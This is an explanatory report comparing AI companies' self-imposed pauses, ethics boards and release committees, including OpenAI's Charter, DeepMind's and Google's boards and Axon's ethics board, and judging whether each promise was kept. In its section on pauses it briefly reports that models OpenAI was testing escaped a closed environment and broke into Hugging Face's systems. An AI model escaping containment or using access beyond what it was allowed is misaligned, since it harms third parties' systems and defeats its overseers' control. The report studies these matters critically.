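# Pauses, Ethics Boards and Release Committees Announced by AI Companies: What Was Promised and What Happened

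## Three kinds of promise and how to judge them

Since about 2014, AI companies have publicly promised to restrain themselves by stopping or delaying work on a system, listening to an ethics board, or letting a committee decide whether a product is ready for release. Few laws required them to do this, and the companies usually wrote the terms themselves. In an early case, Google agreed to set up an ethics board when it bought the London research company DeepMind in 2014. By 2026 the promises extended to the training of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time.

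An announced pause is a company's public statement that it has stopped or delayed the training, release or sale of an AI system, or will do so. Amazon announced one in June 2020, barring police from using its face recognition software for a year. An ethics board is a named group, made up wholly or partly of outsiders, that advises on or decides what a company should build or sell. Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns, founded one in 2018. A release committee is a group within a company or its board of directors that reviews systems before launch and may be able to delay them. One example is the Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

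It matters a great deal whether an ethics board or release committee can block a product or only give advice. Advisers whom the company ignores can protest or resign, but they cannot stop the product. Either kind of body may have or lack a veto, so its name is a poor guide to its power. OpenAI's committee has a veto on paper. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed to restructure its business, the committee can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.

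Pauses also differ in what they stop. A company that pauses a release or a sale still has the system, and can go on using it internally and training its successor. A pause in training bites earlier. It may stop pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from a vast body of data, or reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. The difference mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns to hold OpenAI to its charitable mission, the trouble had begun two months earlier, with models still in training. A veto over release would have come too late. (Staged release, in which a company publishes smaller or more restricted versions of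 a model first, is a milder relative of the release pause.)

A trigger is the stated condition that starts or ends a pause, and it gives outsiders something to compare with events. The most detailed triggers tend to be in safety frameworks, the published policies in which companies link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A statement of intent has no trigger. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), expected "periods" in which the company would need to work with governments and other developers on serious safety problems "before proceeding further". He named no condition that would start such a period, so nobody could show that OpenAI had missed one. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued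 for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wanted AI companies to agree on those limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. This is more ambitious than *Our principles*, but it is also a statement of intent, because it is a proposal for shared standards and not a promise by one company to stop.

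### Why companies promise, and why outsiders struggle to check

Some of the people who make these promises believe in the danger. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Altman said that a 10% risk of catastrophe was unacceptable, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026). Public resignations put pressure on employers who compete for a small pool of researchers. In the same week as Hubinger's reply, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work. The timing suggests that staff and public opinion had some influence, though it cannot show how much.

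Regulation is another motive for making promises. Herbst (2026), in *The Clause That Can't Fire*, relayed an October 2026 report that executives at leading AI companies were planning for the political revolt that might follow an AI catastrophe. They thought no regulation could pass before then, and wanted to educate members of Congress early to shape the rules that followed. If a promise is already in force when lawmakers start writing rules, they can use it as a first draft, or it can be cited as a reason not to write any. Sometimes officials bargain for promises directly. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware extracted from OpenAI before agreeing not to object to its 2025 restructuring.

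The terms of a promise are probably a better guide to whether it will last than the motive behind it. A company can break a sincere promise under pressure, or keep a cynical one because somebody outside the company can enforce it. Such enforcement is one possible reason some promises last.

These promises are hard to check because most of what matters happens in private. Outsiders cannot see whether a training run has stopped, and sometimes they cannot read the rules either. OpenAI has not published the September 2024 board document that sets out the powers of its Safety and Security Committee. As Not For Private Gain complained, OpenAI has also not explained how it interprets "safety and security", the phrase that defines the scope of the committee's veto. The word "pause" is vague too. When Altman hinted in September 2026 at a pact among the leading companies, Oreskovic noted that it was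 unclear whether this meant a full moratorium on some work or only a slowdown, and how anyone would monitor the parties.

Companies have begun to give outside assessors access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Two months later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring systems and have a secure place to work on site. This access should help show whether safeguards work, but it may be less useful for finding out what a board committee asked for last spring and whether management complied.

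### Five questions and five verdicts

Two things need judging. Follow-through is the match between what a company promised and what outsiders can show that it did. Durability is how long a promise or a body kept its original terms and powers. The same five questions apply to every case:

1. What exactly did the company promise?
2. Who could enforce the promise?
3. Was there a costly test, meaning a moment when keeping the promise would cost the company money, time or position?
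4. What happened?
5. What evidence is public?

The question about cost matters a great deal. A company that promises to withhold a product nobody wants to buy gives up nothing, so keeping that promise reveals little about how the company would behave with a product that would sell well.

The answers lead to one of five verdicts:

- Kept: the company did what it had promised, through at least one costly test, and the original terms still stand.
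- Ended on its own terms: the promise contained an end date or an end condition, and the company honoured it until then.
- Revised: the company openly changed the terms, and some recognisable part of the promise remains in force.
- Abandoned: the company stopped honouring the promise before its terms allowed, whether or not it announced the fact.
- Untested: no costly test has come, or nobody outside can establish that one did.

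Any verdict on a promise applies only as of a particular date. A company can keep a promise in one test and break it in the next, or revise it several times before dropping it.

### A worked example: the OpenAI Charter

In 2018, OpenAI, then a young nonprofit laboratory, published a Charter of principles. It described its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if one came close to AGI first.

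OpenAI promised more than a pause, since it would also have to help a competitor. The promise has a trigger, but it is loosely defined. OpenAI left the specifics to case-by-case agreements and offered only an example of a typical condition, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It did not say who would estimate those odds or judge whether a rival's values were sound, and it did not describe the assistance. Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any influence, but being there would make it less likely that a rival would get ahead and trigger the promise.

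Enforcement changed when OpenAI restructured in 2025. Until then, its nonprofit controlled the business, and the attorneys general could enforce its leaders' duty to the charitable purpose, as an earlier comparison by Not For Private Gain explained. The restructuring turned the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public mission. According to Delaware News (2025), the state's news service, Delaware made it a condition that the PBC use the Charter's principles to carry out that mission. The wording in OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General is weaker, committing the company to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The San Francisco Superior Court hears any dispute over that agreement, which neither side can end alone.

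That puts the clause under outside oversight, which most voluntary promises lack, but the oversight is limited. Not For Private Gain welcomed the concession but pointed out that the clause would have to appear in the company's certificate of incorporation to bind it legally, and it does not. A rival laboratory that wanted OpenAI's help would have no obvious way to demand it. The nonprofit's board still appoints the company's directors, but the two boards have nearly the same members, so an order to stop competing would have to come largely from the people who oversee the competing. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, found that after a late appointment in September 2026, only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors did not also sit on the company's board.

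No public record shows OpenAI, a competitor or an attorney general declaring the Charter's condition met. One could argue that the promise has already been tested when keeping it would require a sacrifice, because Anthropic is a close rival that presents itself as safety-conscious, its staff talk of superintelligence as a near prospect, and OpenAI has gone on competing with it. That argument depends on Anthropic being close to AGI as the Charter defines it and getting there before OpenAI, and nobody has the authority to decide either point.

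There is some evidence of how OpenAI might behave if it were. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that in October 2026 Altman told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese account of that report, describes them as an international agency modelled on the one for atomic energy, a merger of the main laboratories, and a single company so far ahead that it could stop everyone else. Altman leaned towards the agency and opposed the single company. The merger comes closest to the old promise. Altman also said that OpenAI could not give up its competitive advantage while it waited for the others to agree. This does not break the Charter, which concerns a rival about to succeed rather than a general agreement to slow down, but it makes it harder to picture OpenAI stepping aside.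 The law may also be an obstacle. Amodei has warned that some forms of coordination between AI companies are legally difficult without government support, and a deal between two competitors to stop competing may be one of them.

OpenAI cited the clause, kept it through a restructuring and then stopped mentioning it in its main statement of principles. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the clause, along with a cap on investors' returns, among the features of the company's structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome. The restructuring removed the cap, but the attorneys general insisted on keeping the Charter. Altman's principles of April 2026 contain no promise to step aside, as Desmarais (2026) noticed in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. In the same document, Altman promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's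 operating principles change, but he did not explain the omission. He did not withdraw the Charter either. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stood by the clause and to describe what it had done to prepare to carry it out.

The Charter and the California agreement are public, but OpenAI has not published a procedure for estimating a rival's odds of success or a draft agreement for assisting one, if either exists.

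The promise is untested. OpenAI has not yet had to give anything up, so it has not kept the promise in any demanding sense. It has not clearly abandoned it either, because the Charter remains a condition of the restructuring and omitting a clause from a new document does not repeal it. The promise would count as abandoned if OpenAI said plainly that it would go on competing whatever happened, and as revised if it openly announced a narrower trigger. Because no one is responsible for declaring the condition met, the clause could stay untested until AGI arrives.

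### Which cases get recorded

The public record covers conflict better than routine oversight. Journalists write about boards that collapse or whose members resign in protest, and the people involved give interviews, but usually nothing is published when a committee asks for another month of testing and gets it. For example, Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that it had met no pushback. Without the lawsuit, outsiders might still think the committee had never used its powers. They still do not know which models it delayed, or why, and Kolter is not a fully disinterested witness to his own committee's work.

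Failures can also go unreported, because a company may let a promise lapse without telling anyone. A reporter noticed that the Charter's promise was missing from the new principles only by comparing the two documents. So a count of famous cases probably understates how often internal bodies have worked, and it may also miss promises that lapsed unannounced.

Even a well-documented change can be hard to classify, because a broken promise and a justified revision can look alike from outside. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that generates text, because it feared people would misuse it. Altman now calls this "a misplaced worry". If he is right, holding the model back for good would have been a mistake, and companies should relax restrictions when the evidence supports it. Yet a company that had merely tired of a burdensome promise would give the same explanation.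 It helps to ask whether the company published the evidence that changed its mind, and whether anyone outside the company had to approve the change. A revision made just as the promise becomes hard to keep also deserves more suspicion than one made a year earlier. But timing can mislead, because that is often also when people first find out whether the promise's terms made sense.

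## The ethics boards of Google and DeepMind, 2014–2025

DeepMind had a strong bargaining position when it negotiated its sale to Google in 2013. The company, founded in London three years earlier by Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, had plenty of cash, and Hassabis had sketched out a plan to fund its research by designing games. The founders wanted to build AGI and cared a great deal about who would control it. Google bought the company for $600m in January 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to guard against abuse of the technology.

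### The board in the sale agreement

The public learned of the board only through a leak to The Information. Senior people at DeepMind later confirmed that it existed and cited it as evidence that the company was leading the way on ethics. They would not say who sat on it, what it discussed or even whether it had officially met. *Deep Mind* (2018), a copy of a Guardian article, reports that the newspaper put these questions to both companies several times after the sale and got one answer on the record.

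The most detailed account of the board's powers came five years after the sale, in Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*. *DeepMind and Google* describes a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers drew up and the two companies signed in the year before the sale. The contract gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist. If this is accurate, the board could decide what happened to the technology rather than only advise on it, a power hardly any other ethics board has had. But the account rests on one anonymous source, and DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the contract.

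A second anonymous source told Hodson that all three DeepMind founders sat on the board. Their membership would help to protect DeepMind from Google, but it would be less useful as a check on DeepMind itself. No public document specifies who would declare that AGI had arrived under the contract, and OpenAI's promise to assist a rival close to AGI has the same gap.

Outsiders did attend at least one meeting, held in 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman were there, and by the end of that year both were backing a new competitor, OpenAI. In a passage quoted in a book review on a web forum, Sebastian Mallaby writes in *The Infinity Machine*, his book about DeepMind, that Hassabis was angry because they had come as guests, listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they heard.

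The board with outside members most likely failed because people who knew enough about AI to advise DeepMind, and had enough money and standing to be worth consulting, were also well placed to compete with it. This explanation is an inference. It is also unclear when the board ended, since Hodson's source described the founders as sitting members in 2019. No adviser is known to have resigned publicly, as members of Axon's board later did.

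### DeepMind's bid for independence

Hassabis had expected DeepMind to operate as a separate entity that drew on Google's money and computers. In addition to the ethics board, DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking legal separation from Google, through proposals that included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use. Google's parent company, Alphabet, called off the talks in late April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

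DeepMind had lost most of its leverage by then. Before the sale it could walk away from the deal, but afterwards it depended on Alphabet to cover losses that grew from £282m in 2017 to £477m in 2019. Google's executives were saying that the company's future lay in AI, and the news site TechYes concluded that Google could not grant anything like nonprofit status if it wanted a return on its investment. Hodson explained that DeepMind's remaining strengths were informal: the loyalty of its researchers to Hassabis, a run of good publicity, and the sympathy of Larry Page, the Google co-founder who ran Alphabet until December 2019.

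In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to speed up its response to ChatGPT. The companies have not said what became of the 2013 contract.

### The panel that could speak freely

DeepMind's health business had a much more open ethics board. In 2015, the company began working with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), on Streams, an app that alerts doctors to signs of acute kidney injury. The app used no AI. To test it, the trust sent DeepMind five years of confidential, identifiable records on 1.6 million patients. In February 2016, Suleyman set up a division called DeepMind Health, with an Independent Review Panel of nine unpaid outsiders. They included Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*, and Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, who became the panel's chair.

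Suleyman picked the members of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel and said he wanted critics. "We need people like that, to yell at us," he wrote in the panel's first annual report (2017). The members signed no secrecy agreement and could speak to the press at any time. They set their own agenda, had their own secretariat and could commission any expert without DeepMind's approval, but they had no veto. DeepMind gave them a budget of £50,000, let them overspend it by about £9,000 in the first year, and asked only for an annual report in return.

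Suleyman and King (2017), in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, said the reviewers had full access to the company's work. The panel used its freedom to hire lawyers, security testers and clinical reviewers. The testers found 11 weaknesses in DeepMind's systems, ten minor and one of medium severity. The clinical reviewers liked the technology but thought DeepMind had not always understood how hard it would be to introduce it in hospitals. A study of the app's design noted that clinicians could not use the screen while wearing surgical gloves.

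The reviewers were less critical of DeepMind over the patient records. Their lawyers advised that DeepMind had only processed the data on the hospital's behalf, so any breach of data protection law was the hospital's responsibility, and the panel declined to comment further. The same week, the Information Commissioner, Britain's privacy regulator, found that the Royal Free had broken the law in supplying the records. The commissioner agreed that DeepMind was only a processor, so the legal advice was sound. But the panel could have held DeepMind to a higher standard than the law, and it did not do so on the issue the public cared about most.

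Opinion on the report was divided. Hetan Shah, who ran the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that other companies handling sensitive data should copy the arrangement. The privacy campaigners at medConfidential thought the reviewers were far too soft. The panel had called for a new way to test software without exposing confidential records, and medConfidential replied that such methods already existed and DeepMind had not used them. Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* reported that the reviewers did not seem sure how the company applied AI to medical records.

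The second report, which the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) published in June 2018, was tougher and more perceptive. It complained that DeepMind Health had not explained how it meant to make money, and warned against locking hospitals into its systems. It also pointed out that the company's website promised never to connect patient data to Google services, while a breast-screening project was going to use Google's cloud. (The panel thought this was probably good security, but wanted the promise put in plain words.)

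The reviewers most wanted to know how far DeepMind Health could resist if Alphabet told it to break a promise. Much of what they admired went beyond what the law required, so they asked, "Could this all be ended?" They urged the company to entrench its separation from Alphabet and find ways to make its voluntary commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners. Dominic King, who helped lead the division, welcomed the scrutiny in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, writing that "pioneering technology should be matched with pioneering oversight" (King, 2018).

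The panel's question was answered five months later, on 13 November 2018, when DeepMind announced that its health team was moving to Google. Research Professional News reported that the move would end the panel. According to BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*, the company explained that the panel had been "a governance structure for DeepMind Health as a UK entity", and that the team was now joining something global. Partner hospitals had three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind told Hodson that no contract had yet moved to Google, that none would without the hospital's consent, and that patient data could not be used to provide other Google products.

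Mike Bracken had already left the panel in December 2017 because he thought it was closer to window-dressing than to oversight, according to several people who spoke to Hodson. Bracken had asked for powers like those of a company's non-executive directors, and Suleyman had scoffed. (DeepMind said it had no recollection of this.) The panel's second report mentioned Bracken only as one of three departing members. Huppert disagreed with him, arguing that the freedom to speak openly was more radical than a directorship, since directors owe their company confidentiality. The panel used that freedom to publish two useful reports, which included a precise warning about what was about to happen, but only someone with formal power could have slowed the transfer to Google.

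### Nine days in spring 2019

Four months after DeepMind announced the transfer, Google set up an ethics board for the whole company. On 26 March 2019, Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. Its eight members were to serve through 2019, meet four times starting in April and publish a summary report by the end of the year, according to VentureBeat's *Google gathers an external panel to consider AI challenges* (2019).

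The members were:

- Alessandro Acquisti, a professor of information technology at Carnegie Mellon University
- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician
- Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath
- William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state
- De Kai, a computer scientist
- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford
- Dyan Gibbens, chief executive of the drone maker Trumbull
- Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank

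Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council had no veto. In its founding document, Google (2019) asked members for "a diverse set of perspectives to inform our work". ITPro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI* reported that Walker told reporters Google wanted to see what agenda the members would set. On Thursday 28 March, Floridi's college celebrated his appointment in *Professor Floridi appointed to Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council* (Exeter College, Oxford, 2019), which said the members would consider face recognition and fairness in machine learning.

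Acquisti withdrew within days, writing on Twitter that the council was not "the right forum" for such work. On 1 April, a group called Googlers Against Transphobia published a letter demanding that Google remove James, whose organisation had opposed LGBT rights. CNN's *Google employees demand removal of conservative member from AI-ethics council* (2019) reported the group's argument that choosing James showed Google valued "proximity to power" over the wellbeing of trans people, other LGBTQ people and immigrants. Someone at Google had defended the appointment by saying that James was there for "diversity of thought". The group called this a weaponisation of the language of diversity (letter excerpted in Boing Boing, 2019).

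Support for the letter grew quickly. MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019) reported almost a thousand signatures that Monday, some from academics and people at other companies. The copy in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019) lists 2,476 Google employees as a group. Bryson tried to put the row in proportion but made it worse by remarking, "believe it or not, I know worse about one of the other people", which ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week* quoted.

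On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google told the news site Vox that it was closing the council (Piper 2019, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*). Walker added a note to the original post saying that ATEAC "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment, and that the company would go "back to the drawing board" and find other ways of getting outside opinions.

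The petitioners objected to one of the council's members. Several of the specialists in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* also criticised how Google had chosen the members. Patrick Lin, a philosopher, said that an ethics council with one philosopher was like a law council with one lawyer. Ellen Pao, who founded the diversity group Project Include, faulted Google for not telling members whom they would be working with.

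Others thought that no choice of members could have saved the council. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University doubted that four meetings a year could affect products that engineers revise constantly. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness said such a body needed the authority to refuse projects. In Candelon, Evgeniou and Courtaux (2022), in *Your business needs an A.I. watchdog*, the charge sheet is longer: members were unpaid, and nobody had settled which projects they would monitor, to whom they would report or which executive would act on their advice. (Two of these authors worked for BCG, a consultancy with corporate clients in AI, so their enthusiasm for better-designed boards is not entirely disinterested.)

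The choice of members explains the timing of the closure better than the council's design does. Staff did not petition about reporting lines, and the council closed before its weak design could do any harm. But the design helps to explain why Google closed it so readily. Google would have angered conservatives by removing James and prolonged its fight with employees by keeping her, but it lost very little by closing a body with no duties and no work under way. A better design might not have saved the council either, since DeepMind's health panel had money, access and permission to publish, and its owner still closed it.

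Acquisti declined to say more to the Press Herald, a newspaper in Maine. Bryson had been willing to stay. Before the council closed, Bryson defended its political diversity and rejected the idea that it was only for show, saying, "I just don't think Google is that stupid." Afterwards, Bryson still hoped that Google had wanted help with hard problems and would find another way to get it. Liz O'Sullivan, who had left the AI company Clarifai over its military work, told the Press Herald that companies that set up oversight bodies with no power to restrain them seem to do it for publicity.

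### The AI Principles and the weapons pledge

Google employees had successfully opposed management before their protest ended ATEAC. In 2018 thousands of them petitioned against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for using AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to continue the work, and in June it published its AI Principles. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons, surveillance that violated international norms, and anything that broke international law or human rights. But he said Google would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training, and would adapt its approach as it learned.

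Google set up an internal review process to apply the Principles. A staff team made the first assessment, and a council of senior executives handled the hardest cases. Walker said in December 2018 that the company had carried out more than 100 reviews and was holding back a general-purpose face recognition service as a result. But academics, campaigners and senior people at technology companies had consistently told Evan Selinger, a philosopher at Rochester Institute of Technology, that the Principles were flexible enough for Google to avoid any real sacrifice and that there was no well-defined way to enforce them.

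The best evidence against that view is from October 2018, when Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10bn. Google said it could not be sure that the work would fit the Principles, and that it lacked some of the required government certifications. The second reason makes the sacrifice look smaller, because Google might well have lost the bid anyway.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list of applications it would not pursue. Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the new Principles in a blog post. They wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. Google replaced the list with a promise of human oversight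 and due diligence in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

Hassabis took part in this even though he and DeepMind's other founders had reportedly made a ban on military use a condition of the 2014 sale. In May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts and create a new body to keep DeepMind's technology from military customers. A much larger petition had been enough to change Google's course in 2018. But by 2025 rival AI companies were openly working with the US military, which made the pledge harder to keep, and Google no longer gave in to employee pressure.

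### What Google DeepMind has now

Google DeepMind's account of its governance describes two internal councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council, which executives Lila Ibrahim and Helen King have chaired, reviews research, projects and partnerships against the AI Principles. The AGI Safety Council, led by Legg, deals with extreme risks from more powerful future systems. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the laboratory draws up a response plan when a model comes close to a dangerous level of capability, and bodies such as these two councils review the plan.

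These are release committees run by insiders. This has advantages over ATEAC because members see unreleased models and can meet more than four times a year if they need to. But the people who review a launch work for the company that wants it. The public can read the councils' remits but not a list of the models they have delayed or the conditions they have set. At OpenAI, Kolter at least disclosed in testimony that a committee had twice asked for a delay.

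Outsiders have also had to wait for the safety evidence. Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, its leading model in spring 2025, weeks after releasing the model, and an AI governance expert quoted in Fortune called the report "meager". When Google publishes the evidence after a launch, outsiders cannot tell whether a council examined it closely before approving the release.

### Verdicts

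| Promise | Who could enforce it | Costly test | What happened | Public evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics board from the 2014 sale, with control of any AGI | DeepMind, through a private contract | The talks on independence, which failed in 2021 | Outsiders disappeared from view; Alphabet chose a board made up mostly of Google executives | Leaks and anonymous sources | Abandoned as a board with outsiders; AGI clause untested |
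| Independent Review Panel, 2016 | Nobody; members could publish or resign | Transfer of the health team to Google in 2018 | Two critical reports, then closure | Both reports and the studies behind them | Abandoned |
| ATEAC, 2019 | Nobody formally; staff could protest | The staff revolt | Closure after nine days | Terms, membership and closing statement | Abandoned |
| Pledge not to build AI for weapons, 2018 | Google's management; staff could protest | Pentagon cloud bid in 2018; growing military demand by 2025 | Google left the bidding, then deleted the pledge | Old and new Principles; few review decisions | Abandoned after almost seven years |
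| Google DeepMind's internal councils | The laboratory's own executives | None that outsiders can establish | Councils review models and projects in private | Remits, but no record of decisions | Untested |

The conclusion about the 2014 board is the least certain, because the contract is secret and may have allowed everything that followed. Alphabet broke no known promise when it refused DeepMind independence in 2021, because the talks never produced an agreement.

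In 2017 the health panel's reviewers thanked DeepMind for assurances that its funding was "an ongoing commitment". Five months before the closure, DeepMind also agreed that the panel would judge it every year against 12 principles, including privacy, transparency and reasonable profit. Neither report made the panel's existence depend on who owned the health team. Google could argue that the panel's remit ended when the British division it reviewed ceased to exist, but Streams continued under Google.

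Google's AI Principles as a whole count as revised. Google announced the change, it still has AI Principles, and Pichai had said from the start that the approach might adapt. These facts also make a better case for calling the weapons pledge revised, but that pledge was a flat refusal to build a kind of product, and a promise of oversight and due diligence allows Google to build it.

The two internal councils have outlived every ethics board with outside members that Google or DeepMind set up. Their survival is weak evidence that they restrain anyone, because a committee that never objected would survive just as easily. A documented delay to a valuable model would be much better evidence. Google declared its support for slower AI development in September 2026, which may give the councils an occasion to order such a delay.

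## Axon's ethics board and the Taser drone, 2018–2025

Axon, an Arizona company that sells weapons, cameras and software to the police, had an outside ethics board for four years. Like the panels that Google closed, the board had no veto, but Axon promised in writing to consult its members about new products and let them publish their advice. In 2019, Axon followed the board's advice and kept face recognition off its body cameras. In June 2022, it announced a plan, which the board had never reviewed, to put Taser-armed drones in schools. Nine of the twelve members resigned, and Axon paused the project three days after announcing it.

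Axon was called Taser until 2017, after its best-known product, which fires barbed probes and uses electricity to make a person's muscles contract. Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues (2023), all former members of the board, reported in *Axon's Project ION* that 94% of American police agencies had Tasers. Axon is also the country's largest maker of body cameras, and it sells the software police forces use to store their footage.

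### A right to be consulted

Axon set up its ethics board in April 2018 and picked the first members itself. By the following summer the board had 11 members, including lawyers, technologists and people with police backgrounds. Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University, later chaired it, and the Policing Project, a centre Friedman directs there, ran the board's meetings and research. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings, whereas DeepMind's health reviewers had worked unpaid.

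The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) says the board's job was to advise, "not to formally approve particular products". The board's six operating principles were all written as commitments by Axon. In the most important one, Axon promised to discuss new products with the board before launch if they raised ethical concerns. Other principles required the company to explain how its algorithms worked and what data it had trained them on. Axon employees with worries about a product could take them to a designated board member.

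The members also signed confidentiality agreements. They could speak freely about Axon's public products, but not about products in development, even if Axon later dropped them. So the public would normally learn of the board's advice on a product only after Axon had disclosed the product.

Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon invited to join the board declined, some of them because of these agreements. In an open letter to the new board, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the NAACP and 40 other groups argued that an ethics process would have no legitimacy unless it centred on people from the most heavily policed communities. They also wanted the board to declare real-time face recognition on body cameras unethical in every circumstance. The board's members admitted that they were not as diverse as they should be.

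The members were happier with the company. After a year they called Axon "fastidious" about the operating principles and could not recall it failing to answer a request for information. Their main complaint was that Axon's presentations took up too much of the early meetings. In one case they had also learned that a product was in development only shortly before they were due to discuss it.

### The face recognition promise

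The board spent more of its first year on face recognition than on anything else. It was mainly concerned with face matching, in which software identifies someone by comparing their face with a database. In June 2019 it concluded that the technology was too unreliable for body cameras. Matching worked poorly under real conditions and made more mistakes with people of colour, women and the young. The members said they would reconsider if the technology became far more accurate and performed equally well across races, genders and other groups, though even then they might not approve it.

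The board asked Axon to commit not to develop face matching, either for cameras or for its evidence software. Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, made a narrower promise. Axon would "not be commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time", according to the statement quoted in Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*. Yet the Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*, a summary on the centre's website, records that Axon agreed to the board's request not to proceed with development. This difference mattered when Axon later returned to the technology.

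Axon gave up little in the short run by making the promise. Nobody at the company was working on a face matching product. Smith had told investors in August 2018 that the technology was not accurate enough for body cameras, as Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras* reported. Batteries could not power continuous scanning through an officer's shift. Axon might have lost part of the market anyway, because legislators in California and Massachusetts were considering bills against the technology, as the ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on Axon's Decision to Ban Facial Recognition on Body Cameras* pointed out on the day of the announcement.

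Axon gave up a chance of future income. Body cameras were getting cheaper, and the company was turning to software subscriptions for growth. Real-time face recognition could have helped sell those subscriptions, according to NPR's *Body Camera Maker Weighs Adding Facial Recognition Technology* (2018).

Smith credited the board with the decision, saying in an interview for *Taser maker won't use facial recognition bodycams* that "without this ethics board we may have moved forward" too early. He had doubted the technology before the board reported, so the board probably did not change his mind about whether the technology was ready, but it did get him to state his position publicly, alongside a list of conditions that outsiders could consult later.

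The members believed they had also influenced Axon's decisions to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media and to support laws controlling licence plate readers, the subject of their second report. Axon had sometimes rejected their advice.

### A year of work on the drone

In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, a Taser that police could mount on a drone or a robot. The argument for it was that a Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers who face an armed person from farther away often use a gun. A Taser on a drone might let them stop the person without killing anyone or putting themselves in danger.

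The board considered only this use, which it thought the most persuasive, and designed a pilot programme around it. A human would make every decision to fire, and the weapon would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing complied with the rules. Local legislators would have to authorise the drones, and police would publish video of each incident. Axon could disable the drones of any force that misused them. The members then voted on whether Axon should run the pilot, assuming it adopted every safeguard they asked for.

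In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against a trial of the Taser drone in a few cities. The four in favour stressed that American police shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year. They thought the safeguards were strong enough to justify the trial, and some were reassured that elected legislators would have to agree.

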